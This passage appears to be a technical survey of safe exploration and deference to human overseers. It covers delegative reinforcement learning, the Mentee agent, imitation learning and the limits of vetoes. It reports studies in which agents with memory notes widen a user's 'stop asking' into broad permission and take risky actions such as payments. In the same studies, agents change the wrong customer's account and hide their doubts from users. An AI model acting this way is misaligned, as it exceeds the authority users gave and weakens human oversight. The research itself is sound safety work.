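People who have to answer many questions may tell the agent to stop asking. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fisac and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent that keeps notes between sessions is told this. The agent first did one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user told it not to keep asking, and the agent usually recorded the instruction in a note. In a new session, the agent faced one of 300 simulated high-stakes tasks, such as a payment to an unverified account. In each task, asking the user or making a simple check would have revealed a problem.

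Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead without asking or checking less than 1% of the time. With notes, Sonnet did so in 66% to 81% of runs and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the task type. The effect was about as strong in everyday tasks as in coding, although all the chores were coding tasks. Of 599 notes, 93% recorded a broader permission than the user had given. More accurate notes would help only partly, since the models still acted unsafely in 10% to 60% of runs when they had the original conversation instead of notes. Liang and colleagues designed the tasks to provoke failures, so these rates do not predict how often agents fail in ordinary use. In these experiments the agent decided when to ask. A gate outside the agent would require approval regardless of the notes, if it classed the call as dangerous.

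Asking also helps only if someone can see that there is something to ask about. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to take irreversible actions, such as cancelling Sophia Silva's flight reservation when two reservations might match the name. They varied what the search tool returned and measured how often the agent went ahead.

| Search result | 36 earlier models | Three newest models |
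|---|---|---|
| One reservation, and only one exists | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, and both are listed | 20% | 0% |
| Two exist, one is shown with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
| Two exist, one is shown with no sign of the other | 79% | 93–100% |

The newest models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, looked up the other reservation whenever the count revealed that it existed. In the last row, they had no reason to look. As in Heaven or Hell, if nothing the agent can read distinguishes the two cases, it must act equally often in both unless it asks first. A person approving the cancellation couldn't distinguish them either if the request showed only one reservation.

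Zhao and colleagues then added a second customer with the same name and postcode to an existing test of retail service. When the lookup returned the wrong customer first, 13 earlier models changed that customer's account in about a quarter of conversations, and two of the newest did so in about a fifth. A different lookup returned an account only after the user's street matched, which made such errors impossible if the user was truthful and knew the street. With this lookup, agents completed 66.5% of tasks, compared with 66.0% without the second customer.

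Making an action reversible did not make agents more open about their doubts. Zhao and colleagues consider it acceptable for an agent to act first if it tells the user about its doubt while the user can still undo the action. When they gave 13 earlier models a tool for restoring records, models that had held back acted more often. Twelve models went ahead in runs where the search counted a second record, and 11 of them told the user about the doubt in at most half of the runs where they went ahead.

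### Dangers the overseer does not recognise

Cohen and colleagues concede that vetoes are a better solution than their own agent, Mentee, if the overseer can recognise risky actions as they arise. They compare a veto to keyhole surgery because it disturbs an otherwise successful agent as little as possible.

However, they believe that in many complex environments a person may avoid a very dangerous sequence of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not see the danger if an agent proposed it. With ten actions to choose from at each step, there are $10^{20}$ possible sequences of twenty steps. A skilled person uses very few of them and never has to judge the rest, but an overseer with a veto must judge whichever ones the agent proposes, often one step at a time. The overseer may then recognise the danger too late to prevent it, as a driver watching a car gather speed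 may recognise the danger too late to brake.

This objection is most serious for the agents in the destruction theorem, which eventually try every sequence that the overseer keeps allowing. A mentor who acts in the agent's place only has to avoid the fatal sequence, and can do so without knowing it is dangerous.

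## Delegating actions to an advisor when the number of states is finite

A mentor who acts in the agent's place can't take over at every step, so the agent needs a rule for when to ask. Early designs used simple warning signs. Clouse (1997) had the learner ask when its Q-values for the available actions were close together, since it then had little reason to prefer one action over another. Hans and colleagues (2008) had it ask when there was a high chance of a low reward. García and Fernández (2012) had it ask when no state it already knew was similar to the current one.

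All of these signs can be missing when an agent is one action away from a trap. If a robot wrongly rates the valley far above the ridge, its Q-values are far apart, so under Clouse's rule it does not ask for help. It also cannot estimate the chance of a low reward from an action it has no data on. And a lethal action that it has never taken may be available in a state it knows well.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, proved what she believed to be the first regret bound for an agent that avoids traps by asking for help. She had in mind tasks such as surgery or controlling a spaceship, where one mistake can be fatal and no simulator is accurate enough to train in. An agent needs prior knowledge to avoid traps, and people who can already do the task have it. Much of this knowledge is intuitive and hard to write down, so Kosoy lets the agent acquire it by delegating individual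 actions to an advisor.

### A merely sane advisor

Kosoy calls the mentor an advisor and uses "delegating" to mean deferring to it. The environment is an MDP with finitely many states and actions, and the agent knows the reward for each state. At each step, the agent either takes an ordinary action or chooses an extra one, "delegate". If it delegates, the advisor picks an ordinary action, which has the same effect as if the agent had taken it. The agent then sees the advisor's action and the resulting state.

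The guarantee depends on defining an action as unsafe if it lowers the best average reward the agent can expect in the long run, and safe otherwise. Zurek and Chen call these unsafe actions gain-dropping. An agent that takes only safe actions can't lose long-run value through a series of small losses, as it could with an overseer who blocks only large ones.

An advisor is $\varepsilon$-sane if two things are true in every state:

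- It takes only safe actions.
- With probability greater than $\varepsilon$, it takes an action that is optimal for a sufficiently far-sighted agent.

Kosoy has described such an advisor as "merely sane". It can waste most of its time, as long as it never enters a trap and occasionally takes the best action. An earlier design, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, required a better advisor. Only the advisor could see the rewards, so the agent had to infer them from the advisor's behaviour, and the advisor had to choose the optimal action more often than any other. An advisor that usually did something harmless but useless would have misled the agent.

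### The algorithm

The agent starts with a list of $N$ hypotheses. Each pairs a possible transition function with a possible policy for the advisor, and the advisor in each pair must be sane for that environment. One of the pairs must be true. The agent gives each a probability of $1/N$. For each hypothesis it also works out an optimal policy, using only actions that the advisor in that hypothesis takes with probability greater than $\varepsilon$. It then works in blocks of $T$ steps:

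1. At the start of a block, it draws one hypothesis at random according to the current probabilities.
2. At each step, it looks up the action $a$ that is optimal under this hypothesis in the current state.
3. It takes $a$ if every hypothesis that still has a positive probability implies that the advisor might take $a$ in this state. Otherwise it delegates.
4. It updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, if it delegated, the advisor's action.
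5. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$, and rescales the rest.

If the agent discards the hypothesis it drew, then for the rest of the block it takes any action that passes the test in step 3, and delegates when none does. Without the delegation and the discarding, the algorithm would be Thompson sampling, which Kosoy calls posterior sampling.

The test in step 3 checks whether the advisor might take an action, rather than checking directly whether the action leads to a trap. If the true hypothesis is on the list, any action that passes is one the real advisor sometimes takes, so it is safe, because the real advisor takes only safe actions. The agent doesn't need to have seen the advisor take the action in that exact state. If every remaining hypothesis implies that an advisor who crosses a bridge by day would also cross it at night, seeing one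 crossing by day is enough for crossing at night to pass the test.

### An example with two bridges

Suppose a robot works between a depot, where each step earns 0, and a building site, where each step earns 1. At the depot, the robot can wait, cross the north bridge or cross the south bridge. One bridge leads to the site, where any action takes the robot back to the depot. The other collapses and drops the robot into a river, the only trap, where it earns 0 forever.

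The robot considers two hypotheses. Under North, the north bridge is sound, and the advisor at the depot waits 90% of the time and crosses north 10% of the time. South is the same with the directions swapped. At the site, the advisor picks an action at random under either hypothesis. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, the advisor is sane in both cases, because waiting leaves the site within reach and crossing the sound bridge is optimal.

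Suppose North is true. If the robot draws North, it plans to cross the north bridge. The advisor would never do that if South were true, so the robot delegates. If it draws South, it plans to cross the south bridge, which the advisor would never do if North were true, so it delegates again. The robot could safely wait without delegating, but waiting is not the best action under either hypothesis, and the robot would learn nothing from it.

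The advisor will probably wait too. Waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses, so their probabilities stay at one half and the robot delegates again. On average, the advisor crosses the north bridge after ten delegations. This is impossible under South, so South's probability drops to zero and the robot never delegates again.

| Action at the depot | Before the advisor first crosses | Afterwards |
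|---|---|---|
| Wait | passes the test, but no hypothesis recommends it | passes the test, but North does not recommend it |
| Cross the north bridge | the robot delegates | the robot crosses by itself |
| Cross the south bridge | the robot delegates | the robot never crosses |

At the site the robot never needs to delegate, because the two hypotheses agree about what the advisor does there.

The threshold $\eta$ has no effect in this version, because waiting is equally likely under both hypotheses. Suppose instead that under South the advisor crosses the south bridge half the time. Each time the advisor waits, South becomes less likely. With $\eta = 0.01$, the robot discards South after eight waits in a row, and then crosses the north bridge without ever having seen the advisor do so. If South is true, the advisor has a 0.4% chance of waiting eight times in a row, in which case the robot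 ends up in the river. Kosoy accepts risks like this one because otherwise the agent could have to keep delegating because of a very unlikely hypothesis.

### Why the agent can do better than its advisor

Once the robot knows which bridge is sound, it crosses every time it is at the depot and earns an average of 0.5 per step. The advisor earns about 0.09 per step, because it spends an average of ten steps at the depot for each step at the site. The robot needs the advisor only to learn which actions are safe. It chooses among them itself, since it knows the rewards and has learned where its actions lead.

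For the same reason, an agent that always delegates can do badly. Kosoy's example is a row of slot machines with no traps, where even an advisor who picks machines at random counts as sane. An agent that always copied this advisor would lose a fixed share of the available reward forever. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is guaranteed only to match its mentor, whereas Kosoy compares her agent with the best possible policy.

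The destruction theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns agents that must become optimal in every computable environment, while Kosoy's agent only has to succeed in environments that come with a sane advisor. In the earlier example of a button that might lead to paradise on the $n$th press, a sane advisor would press it with probability greater than $\varepsilon$ whenever pressing was optimal. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, if pressing was optimal each time, the chance that the advisor never pressed the button in a hundred delegations would be below 0.6%. If the advisor never presses it, the agent can therefore treat this as evidence that there is no paradise to find, without testing the button itself.

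### The regret bound

Kosoy measures regret as a share of the total discounted reward, so it lies between 0 and 1. For $\gamma$ close enough to 1, she proves that under every hypothesis on the list

$$\text{Regret} \leq C \left[ N^6 \ln N \left(\tfrac{1}{\varepsilon} + A\right)(\bar t + 1) \right]^{1/4} (1-\gamma)^{1/4},$$

where $A$ is the number of actions, $C$ is a constant, and $\bar t$ measures the cost of a mistake that the agent can recover from, averaged over the hypotheses.

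An agent with discount factor $\gamma$ looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. The last factor is 0.1 for an agent that looks 10,000 steps ahead and 0.01 for one that looks 100 million steps ahead, so the regret goes to zero slowly as the agent looks further ahead. The number of delegations grows in proportion to $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. It rises only tenfold between these two cases, so the agent handles a growing share of the steps by itself.

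The proof adds up four kinds of loss. If $H = 1/(1-\gamma)$ is the number of steps the agent looks ahead, their sum is at most of the order of

$$\eta N + \frac{\bar t}{T} + \sqrt{\frac{T \ln N}{H\eta}} + \left(A + \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)\frac{T \ln N}{H\eta^2},$$

where the terms stand for the following losses, in order:

- The agent may discard the true hypothesis and then enter a trap. Whenever it discards something, the chance that it discards the truth is at most $\eta$, and it can discard hypotheses at most $N-1$ times.
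- When the agent switches to another hypothesis, it may be in an inconvenient state. This costs it about $\bar t$ each time, and longer blocks mean fewer switches.
- While it follows a wrong hypothesis, it may collect less reward than it could. But if the choice of hypothesis affects its reward, the rewards it receives also tell it something about which hypothesis is right, so this can't go on for long.
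- It may lose reward around the times when it delegates.

Kosoy bounds the number of delegations by comparing the information the agent lacks with the information it gains from each delegation. The agent initially lacks $\ln N$ units of information about which hypothesis is true. When it delegates because of a disagreement, the hypothesis it drew implies that the advisor takes the action with probability greater than $\varepsilon$, and at least one other implies that the advisor never takes it. Both hypotheses have a probability of at least $\eta$, so the advisor's choice gives the agent an average amount of information roughly proportional to $\eta\varepsilon$. The expected number of delegations is therefore at most of the order of $\ln N / (\eta\varepsilon)$. In the first version of the bridge example, the robot lacks $\ln 2 = 0.69$ units. Each delegation has a one-in-ten chance of supplying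 all of it, or 0.069 units on average, which gives the ten delegations.

Kosoy lets $\eta$ shrink as $(1-\gamma)^{1/4}$ and $T$ grow as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$, which makes all four losses fall at the same rate. A more far-sighted agent is therefore slower to discard a hypothesis. Both settings depend on $\gamma$, so the designer must fix it in advance.

The bound is far too loose to predict how an actual agent would perform. With 100 hypotheses, three actions and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even if recoverable mistakes lost no reward and $C$ were 1, the agent would have to look about 60 trillion steps ahead before the bound fell below 1, the highest possible regret. The theorem is valuable because it shows that an agent can learn to act almost optimally in a world with traps and no resets, even when its advisor is often mediocre.

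### Tampering with the reward or the advisor

Kosoy also applies the method to agents that might interfere with their own source of reward or advice. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Kosoy was a research associate, described this extension in a 2019 announcement, *New paper*. A state is called corrupt if the reward or advice there has been tampered with. Under certain assumptions, the agent never enters such a state.

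The change to the algorithm is small. In every hypothesis, the designer replaces the corrupt states with a trap that has reward 0, so the agent avoids them like any other trap. The advisor must never cause corruption from an uncorrupted state. The hypotheses must also correctly specify which states are corrupt, since the agent can't rely on the rewards it would receive there.

One critic doubted that ignorance of traps was the main danger, and worried more about an AI system that causes a catastrophe on purpose. Kosoy replied that many such cases can be seen as ignorance too. For example, one of the agent's hypotheses might predict everything correctly until a critical moment, then make a false prediction that leads the agent into disaster. If the other hypotheses make different predictions about what the advisor would do at that moment, the agent delegates, and the advisor's action counts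 as evidence against the false hypothesis. This works only if the true hypothesis is still among those the agent is considering.

### Trial runs in place of an advisor

Maillard and colleagues (2019), in *Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics*, study a different kind of help. Their learner specifies a policy and asks for a rollout, a trial run of that policy, so it can learn about a dangerous region without entering it. The robot at the depot could ask for a rollout of crossing the north bridge, and a single step would show which bridge was sound, even if nobody knew beforehand.

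The algorithm requests rollouts only when it needs them, and the analysis accounts for them with a measure called active regret. Ortner explains in *Structured and Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, a report on the project that produced this work, that active regret counts each step of a rollout as a step on which the learner acted but earned nothing. The learner therefore can't make its regret look small by requesting endless rollouts.

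Maillard and colleagues prove that in a large class of multichain MDPs, active regret over $T$ steps is at most on the order of $\sqrt{T}$, with only about $\log T$ rollout steps. The $\sqrt{T}$ matches the usual rate for communicating MDPs, so the help adds little to the regret. But as Plaut and colleagues point out, the bound also contains a quantity $\gamma^*$, unrelated to the discount factor, that depends on the MDP. The guarantee can therefore be weaker in some environments than others, and is not a single worst-case bound for the whole class.

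The table shows how the two guarantees scale for an agent that looks a million steps ahead or acts for a million steps. It omits factors that do not depend on the horizon, so the numbers are not predictions.

| | Kosoy | Maillard and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Form of help | the advisor acts in the agent's place | a trial run of a policy the agent chooses |
| Main requirement | an advisor who never enters a trap | a way to try out dangerous policies |
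| Total regret | about 32,000 | about 1,000 |
| Amount of help | about 32 delegations | about 14 rollout steps |

In grid-world experiments, the algorithm did better than R-Max and UCRL, two standard learners that are optimistic about actions they have little data on. This comparison shows the value of help more than the quality of the rule for requesting it, since optimistic learners without help are likely to enter traps.

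Rollouts are easy to run if the designer has an accurate simulator, but Kosoy considers the case where none exists. Someone would then have to run them in the real world, perhaps with a spare robot. Under active regret, losing that robot would count as a single step without reward.

### Where would a safe advisor come from?

Kosoy's theorem requires an advisor who never enters a trap. In online discussions of the work, Kosoy has acknowledged that this assumption is unrealistic for humans.

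Critics have also pointed out that a person who acts sensibly alone may not do so when taking over from an AI system. Suppose the agent is halfway through building a nuclear reactor and delegates the next step to an advisor who doesn't understand reactors, and so has no idea which action is safe. The theorem excludes this case by assuming that the advisor's behaviour depends only on the current state and is sane in every state.

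Kosoy replies that the advisor could keep a diary, which would count as part of the environment. The advisor would not start on a complicated plan, such as a reactor, without first writing its reasoning in the diary. Since the agent may do only what the advisor might do, it too would have to write an explanation first, and one that the advisor could have written. Kosoy concedes that this isn't enough protection, because the agent could record every argument for its plan and none against it. She hopes to strengthen the idea with some form of debate. So far the diary is an informal proposal, and adding its contents to the state would make the number of states enormous.

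Another critic asked whether delegation is any safer than having a person review every action, or just less work for the reviewer. Kosoy answered that the present version is more or less a way to review actions with less work, but a conservative one. Suppose the agent designs a gadget that secretly copies itself without limit. An overseer with a veto might not block it, but an advisor who never builds things it doesn't understand would not have built it, so the agent isn't allowed to build it either. The drawback is that the agent can use only plans that the advisor might have carried out.

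### An advisor with a tiny chance of error

An action passes the safety test whenever the advisor's probability of taking it is above zero, so the guarantee fails if the advisor makes even very rare mistakes. Suppose the advisor in the bridge example crosses the wrong bridge once in a billion visits to the depot. Under both hypotheses, the advisor might then take either bridge, so both bridges pass the test. The robot draws a hypothesis at random, crosses the bridge that is right under that hypothesis, and has an even chance of ending up in the river on its first step.

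When a critic raised this problem, Kosoy confirmed that the published theorem does not limit the agent's risk in such a case. She said the result extends easily to an advisor who takes unsafe actions with some probability $\delta$, provided $\delta$ is much smaller than $\varepsilon$. In the bridge example, the robot could treat an action as safe only if the advisor takes it at least 5% of the time. The wrong bridge would then fail the test, and the robot would go back to delegating. Over ten delegations, the advisor's chance of crossing the wrong bridge would be about one in a hundred million.

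The designer would need to know roughly how large $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$ are. Kosoy suggests that if they are unknown, the designer can let the assumed values shrink as the agent becomes more far-sighted. The regret still goes to zero, but no particular agent has a definite bound any longer. The extension also can't help when good actions are as rare as mistakes. If the advisor crosses the sound bridge in 1% of visits and the wrong one in 1%, its behaviour doesn't reveal which is sound.

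The environment may also contain dangers that the advisor can't avoid, in which case doing nothing unusual is fatal too. MIRI mentions a variant in which the agent can prevent catastrophes that the advisor could not prevent alone. This variant relaxes the assumptions about the advisor, allowing a small probability of losing long-term value while following the advisor's policy.

### Finite states and finite lists of hypotheses

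Plaut and colleagues object that Kosoy, like Maillard and colleagues, assumes a finite number of states. An agent in such a world can eventually ask for help in every state, but a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. They also say that both regret bounds grow linearly with the number of states.

That description does not fit Kosoy's theorem, whose bound grows with the number of hypotheses and does not include the number of states. Kosoy has stressed in discussion that her agent can generalise from what it has seen without waiting for a state to recur. An agent with two hypotheses about a world of a billion states may need to delegate only a few times, as in the bridge example. The number of states could still matter indirectly, since recoverable mistakes may be worse in a larger world.

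But a short list of hypotheses is a strong assumption, because the truth must be on it. If each of 20 bridges could independently be sound or unsound, there are about a million hypotheses, and the bound grows faster than the number of hypotheses. Kosoy has shown that the agent can also learn with an infinite list, though without a bound on how long it takes. Plaut and colleagues add that the agent has to update the probability of every hypothesis, which is intractable unless the list is restricted.

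Kosoy replies that any highly capable agent needs a rich list of hypotheses about the world, including the people in it, so modelling the advisor too should not make the list much harder to choose. A critic responds that real systems probably won't have an explicit list, and that many more hypotheses are likely to produce capable behaviour than behaviour that is both capable and safe. The theorem doesn't settle this disagreement, because it assumes that the list includes the true hypothesis and that the advisor in every hypothesis is sane. Later work drops the restriction to finitely many states, either by letting the agent defer in general environments or by assuming that similar states call for similar actions.

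## Deferring to a mentor when there is much to learn

Cohen, Catt and Hutter propose an agent called Mentee in place of an asymptotically optimal one. It works in general environments and leaves exploration to a mentor. Michael Cohen explains why in a post about the paper, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*: "exploration isn't safe. Don't do it." A trusted person or program should explore instead.

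Cohen and colleagues require only that designers trust the mentor not to cause the harm they are worried about. A flying agent therefore needs a pilot and a surgical agent needs a surgeon, but the mentor does not have to be an expert. An existing program that is safe but mediocre would also do. The difficult part is deciding when to defer to the mentor. Kosoy's agent defers when its hypotheses disagree about what is safe, and Mentee defers when it expects to learn a lot from what the mentor would do.

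### Beliefs about the world and about the mentor

Mentee keeps two probability distributions. One covers every computable environment, and Mentee updates it after each step. The other covers the policies that the mentor might be following. Mentee's own actions are no evidence about the mentor, so it updates this distribution only after deferrals:

$$w(\pi \mid h_{<t}) \propto w(\pi) \prod_{k<t:\; e_k = 1} \pi(a_k \mid h_{<k}),$$

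where $e_k = 1$ if the mentor chose the action at step $k$. The mentor's true policy must be on the list. Both priors must also have finite entropy, which means that the information Mentee lacks at the start is finite on average. The two distributions are independent, so the probability of an environment and a policy together is $w(\nu, \pi) = w(\nu)\,w(\pi)$.

Mentee measures information gain as BayesExp and Inq do, by how much its beliefs change, but it counts what it learns about the mentor as well as about the environment. Learning which of two equally likely environments it is in, for example, gains it 1 bit. Mentee can calculate in advance the average gain from letting the mentor act for $m$ steps, using its current beliefs about what the mentor would do and how the environment would respond.

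A slot machine with two levers shows how this quantity behaves. Each lever pays 1 with some fixed, unknown probability, and the agent initially considers every probability from 0 to 1 equally likely. Suppose the first pull of a lever pays. The density of the agent's belief changes from 1 to $2\theta$, so the gain is $\int_0^1 2\theta \log_2(2\theta)\, d\theta = 0.28$ bits. By symmetry, a pull that doesn't pay is equally informative. Later pulls teach the agent less. If the lever has paid half the time so far, the figures are:

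| Earlier pulls of the lever | Expected gain from one more pull (bits) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.058 |
| 100 | 0.0070 |
| 1,000 | 0.00072 |

After $n$ pulls, the next one is worth about $0.72/n$ bits. (The general expression printed in the paper gives 0.86 bits for the first pull, because a logarithm contains $n+3$ where the derivation gives $n+2$. The rate is still of the order of $1/n$.)

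What Mentee learns by deferring depends on which lever the mentor pulls. Suppose Mentee has seen the left lever pulled 100 times and the right lever never, and is certain that the mentor always pulls left. Deferring would then give Mentee 0.007 bits of information, while pulling the right lever would give it 0.28. BayesExp and Inq would be drawn to the right lever, even if it might be lethal, whereas Mentee seeks only the information it could get from actions the mentor is likely to take.

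### The probability of deferring

At each step, Mentee defers with probability

$$\beta(h_{<t}) = \sum_{m=1}^{\infty} \frac{1}{m^2(m+1)} \sum_{k=0}^{K} \min\left(1,\; \frac{\eta\, V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}}{m}\right),$$

where $K$ is the smaller of $m-1$ and $t$. Otherwise Mentee takes the action with the highest expected future reward under its beliefs about the environment. The parts of the formula work as follows:

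- The number $m$ is the length of a period of mentorship. Mentee considers every length because some lessons take many steps, such as what lies at the end of a long walk that the mentor sometimes takes.
- $V^{\text{IG}}_{m,k}$ is the information that Mentee expected, $k$ steps ago, from $m$ steps of mentorship starting at that moment. It preserves the reason for deferring until the $m$ steps are up. Without it, Mentee might defer once, take back control and turn round before the mentor got anywhere.
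- Dividing by $m$ gives the information per step. The designer chooses $\eta$, and a larger value makes Mentee defer more.
- The minimum and the weight $1/(m^2(m+1))$ keep the total from exceeding 1. There are at most $m$ terms for each length, so length $m$ contributes at most $1/(m(m+1))$. These limits are 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on, and they add up to 1.

Inq's rule is almost the same, but Inq plans its own expeditions and makes them as informative as possible.

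### Why Mentee asks less and catches up with its mentor

Cohen and colleagues prove two theorems for agents that do not become more and more farsighted. With probability 1, the probability of deferring goes to zero, and

$$\liminf_{t\to\infty} \left[ V^{\pi^M}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) - V^{\pi^h}_{\mu}(h_{<t}) \right] \geq 0,$$

where $\pi^M$ is Mentee's policy and $\pi^h$ is the mentor's.

Deferral fades because there is only so much to learn. Let $\rho_m$ be the term for length $m$ with $k=0$, and suppose it exceeded some fixed positive number infinitely often. Each time, $m$ steps of mentorship would promise at least a fixed amount of information. The terms with larger $k$ ensure that Mentee defers for all $m$ steps with probability at least $\rho_m^m$, so it would actually gain a fixed amount on average. It would therefore gain infinite information over its lifetime, which is impossible if it lacked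 only a finite amount at the start. (The slot machine has a continuous range of possibilities, and $0.72/n$ summed over all $n$ is infinite, so the argument needs the restriction to a list with finite entropy.)

The proof also limits how often each term can be large:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \rho_m^{\,m+1}\right] \leq \frac{\eta \cdot \text{entropy of the prior}}{m^2(m+1)\, w(\mu, \pi^h)}.$$

This limit is very loose. Suppose Mentee starts with 1,024 equally likely combinations of environment and mentor, and so lacks 10 bits of information, and $\eta = 0.1$. The one-step term could exceed 0.1 on as many as 51,200 steps, and the three-step term could exceed 0.01 on as many as 2.8 billion. The theorem guarantees that Mentee will eventually need little help, but a designer couldn't use it to plan a mentor's time.

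The result about reward follows in three stages:

1. Once deferral has faded, the mentor's behaviour has almost nothing left to teach. Mentee can then predict accurately what would happen if the mentor took over for any fixed number of steps.
2. Mentee also learns to predict the results of its own policy, since it observes them all the time.
3. Mentee chooses the policy that it believes is best, so it rates its own policy at least as highly as the mentor's. If both estimates are within 0.01 of the truth, Mentee's policy can be at most 0.02 worse.

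Mentee may end up doing better than the mentor, because the mentor's policy is only one of those it compares.

### A ten-by-ten grid

Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee on the same grid where Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling explored until they fell into traps. A trap gives a reward of −30 forever. The grid also has walls, and dispensers that give a reward of 1 with probability 0.75 per step. The nearest dispenser was at least five moves from the start. The mentor avoided the traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee was built to assume that in each cell the mentor picks uniformly from some set of directions, which gives $15^{100}$ possible mentors. It can handle that many only because it can treat each cell separately.

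Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward on average than the other three agents and its own mentor. It deferred on 6.7% of steps (± 2.5 percentage points). It could have done better, but its probability of deferring fell slowly and the mentor tended to lead it away from the dispensers.

The reported figures come from one random seed, though several other seeds gave similar results. The world is tiny, and a single mentor who knows every trap is a generous assumption. The three agents Mentee was compared with had no mentor, so a fairer test of the formula would compare Mentee with an agent that defers on a random 7% of steps.

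The size of the penalty probably protected Mentee as well. Every agent started by treating an unexplored cell as equally likely to be empty, a wall, a dispenser or a trap. For an agent that has found nothing yet, moving into such a cell and staying there is therefore worth about

$$\tfrac14 \times 0.75 - \tfrac14 \times 30 \approx -7.3$$

per step, compared with 0 for staying put. An agent that simply maximises expected reward wouldn't go there alone. If a trap paid 0, as an empty cell does, the same move would be worth about 0.19 and the agent would try it. Inq, BayesExp and Thompson sampling faced the same penalty, but they have reasons to explore that can override it.

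### Satisfying the guarantee from inside a trap

Mentee's guarantee, like the pessimistic agent's, compares values starting from the agent's own history, so Mentee can satisfy it even when already in a trap. Regret, the standard that Plaut and colleagues use, would include the loss from entering the trap.

Mentee can easily get into a trap by itself. Suppose the left lever pays 40% of the time and the right lever is lethal. The mentor knows this and always pulls left, so after watching many pulls, Mentee learns that the left lever pays 40% of the time. It has no evidence about the right lever. Its prior gives a 1% chance that the lever is lethal and otherwise treats every probability of payment as equally likely, so the right lever seems to pay about 49.5% of the time. The next time Mentee acts for itself, it pulls the right lever and never earns anything again. The mentor would earn nothing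 from that position either, so Mentee has met its guarantee, but a mentor working alone would have earned about 400 in the next thousand steps.

The mentor never touched the right lever, but Mentee does not treat this as evidence of danger because its beliefs about the mentor and the environment are independent. In Kosoy's design, each hypothesis pairs an environment with an advisor who is sane in it, so the same behaviour would count as evidence of danger.

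Mentee may also act before it has ever deferred to the mentor. In Heaven or Hell, suppose it assigns probability 0.7 to the first action leading to Heaven, and equal probabilities to the mentor taking either action. Deferring would yield 1.88 bits of information. With $\eta = 0.1$, the value in the experiment, Mentee defers with a probability of only about 10%. Even an enormous $\eta$ would not raise this above 65%, because only the terms with $k=0$ exist at the first step. When Mentee doesn't defer, it takes the first action, and if its prior is misleading it goes to Hell, even though the mentor knew the way to Heaven. Having the mentor act alone for a while at the start would prevent this mistake, but not a similar one at a choice that first appears later.

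Cohen and colleagues concede that, although Mentee's exploration is safe, its behaviour as a whole has no such guarantee, since poor generalisation could lead it to destruction while it is exploiting what it believes. When it isn't deferring, Mentee is a Bayes-optimal agent like AIXI, and its caution depends as heavily on its prior as AIXI's does.

Leaving exploration to a mentor removes the danger described by the destruction theorem. It also reduces AIXI's tendency to settle for too little, because Mentee learns about whatever the mentor does. But it doesn't stop Mentee from taking a bet that looks good but is fatal. The paper left open whether an agent could have a stronger guarantee than matching a mentor and still not be doomed. Later work by Cohen and others extends protection to the actions the agent chooses for itself.

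### Imitating the mentor

An agent avoids bad bets on reward if it doesn't seek reward at all. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, designed an agent that only tries to act as a demonstrator would. It chooses each action as follows:

1. It ranks its models of the demonstrator by probability, and keeps each one whose probability is at least $\alpha$ times the combined probability of that model and all those above it.
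2. It gives each action the lowest probability that any of these models assigns to it.
3. If the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. It uses the remaining probability, $\theta$, to ask the demonstrator to act.

Suppose one model assigns a 60% chance to the demonstrator crossing a bridge and a 40% chance to waiting, while another assigns 10% and 90%. The imitator crosses with a probability of 10%, waits with a probability of 40% and asks with a probability of 50%.

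Let $w(\pi^d)$ be the prior probability of the demonstrator's true policy. With probability at least $1 - \alpha/w(\pi^d)$, the imitator keeps that policy among its models at every step. It then never chooses an action by itself with a higher probability than the demonstrator would. When the steps on which the demonstrator acts for it are included, any action is at most $1+\theta$ times as likely as under the demonstrator, and so at most twice as likely. If the demonstrator has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a fatal error at some step, the imitator's chance of making it is at most two in a billion. Kosoy's published theorem gave no such limit for an advisor who makes rare mistakes.

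The main theorem compares a whole run of the imitator with one in which the demonstrator acts from the start, so the comparison includes any trap the imitator falls into early. It requires that the environment respond to an action in the same way whoever chose it. If an event would be unlikely enough with the demonstrator in charge, it remains unlikely with the imitator. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, the imitator never causes it either, as long as the demonstrator's true policy is among the models the imitator keeps.

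The bound is almost useless for events that are merely rare. With two actions, $\alpha = 0.001$, and $w(\pi^d) = 0.1$, the bound for a run of a thousand steps falls below 1 only if the event's probability under the demonstrator is below about $10^{-345{,}000}$.

The agent also asks less over time, since the sum of the cubes of its query probabilities has a finite expected value. In a toy example, the demonstrator is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, and the imitator considers about half a million possible demonstrators. Over 32,768 steps, of which roughly 12,000 involved a client, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average. No client left in any of the 20 runs. The theorem's bound for this example is about $10^{50}$, so the experiment is much better evidence than the proof that the agent asks for little help. Both the theory and the example assume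 that the true demonstrator is among those the imitator considers, and the designer has to guess that demonstrator's prior probability to choose $\alpha$.

### Seeking reward within the demonstrator's limits

A pure imitator cannot use the reward to improve on its demonstrator. A common compromise in training language models is to let an agent seek reward but limit how far its behaviour may differ from an imitator's. The usual measure of this difference is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how strongly, on average, the agent's actions indicate that the agent rather than the imitator chose them.

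*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this limit can fail with an ordinary Bayesian imitator. Suppose it has never snowed at the depot. The imitator must give some probability to the hypothesis that the demonstrator behaves normally until the first snowfall and then does whatever maximises reward. It fits all the data so far, as does the hypothetical environment that rewards the $n$th press of a button. The agent can therefore wait for snow and then maximise reward. Its divergence from the imitator is limited by the number of bits needed to describe the change of behaviour, however carefully the demonstrator would have acted in snow.

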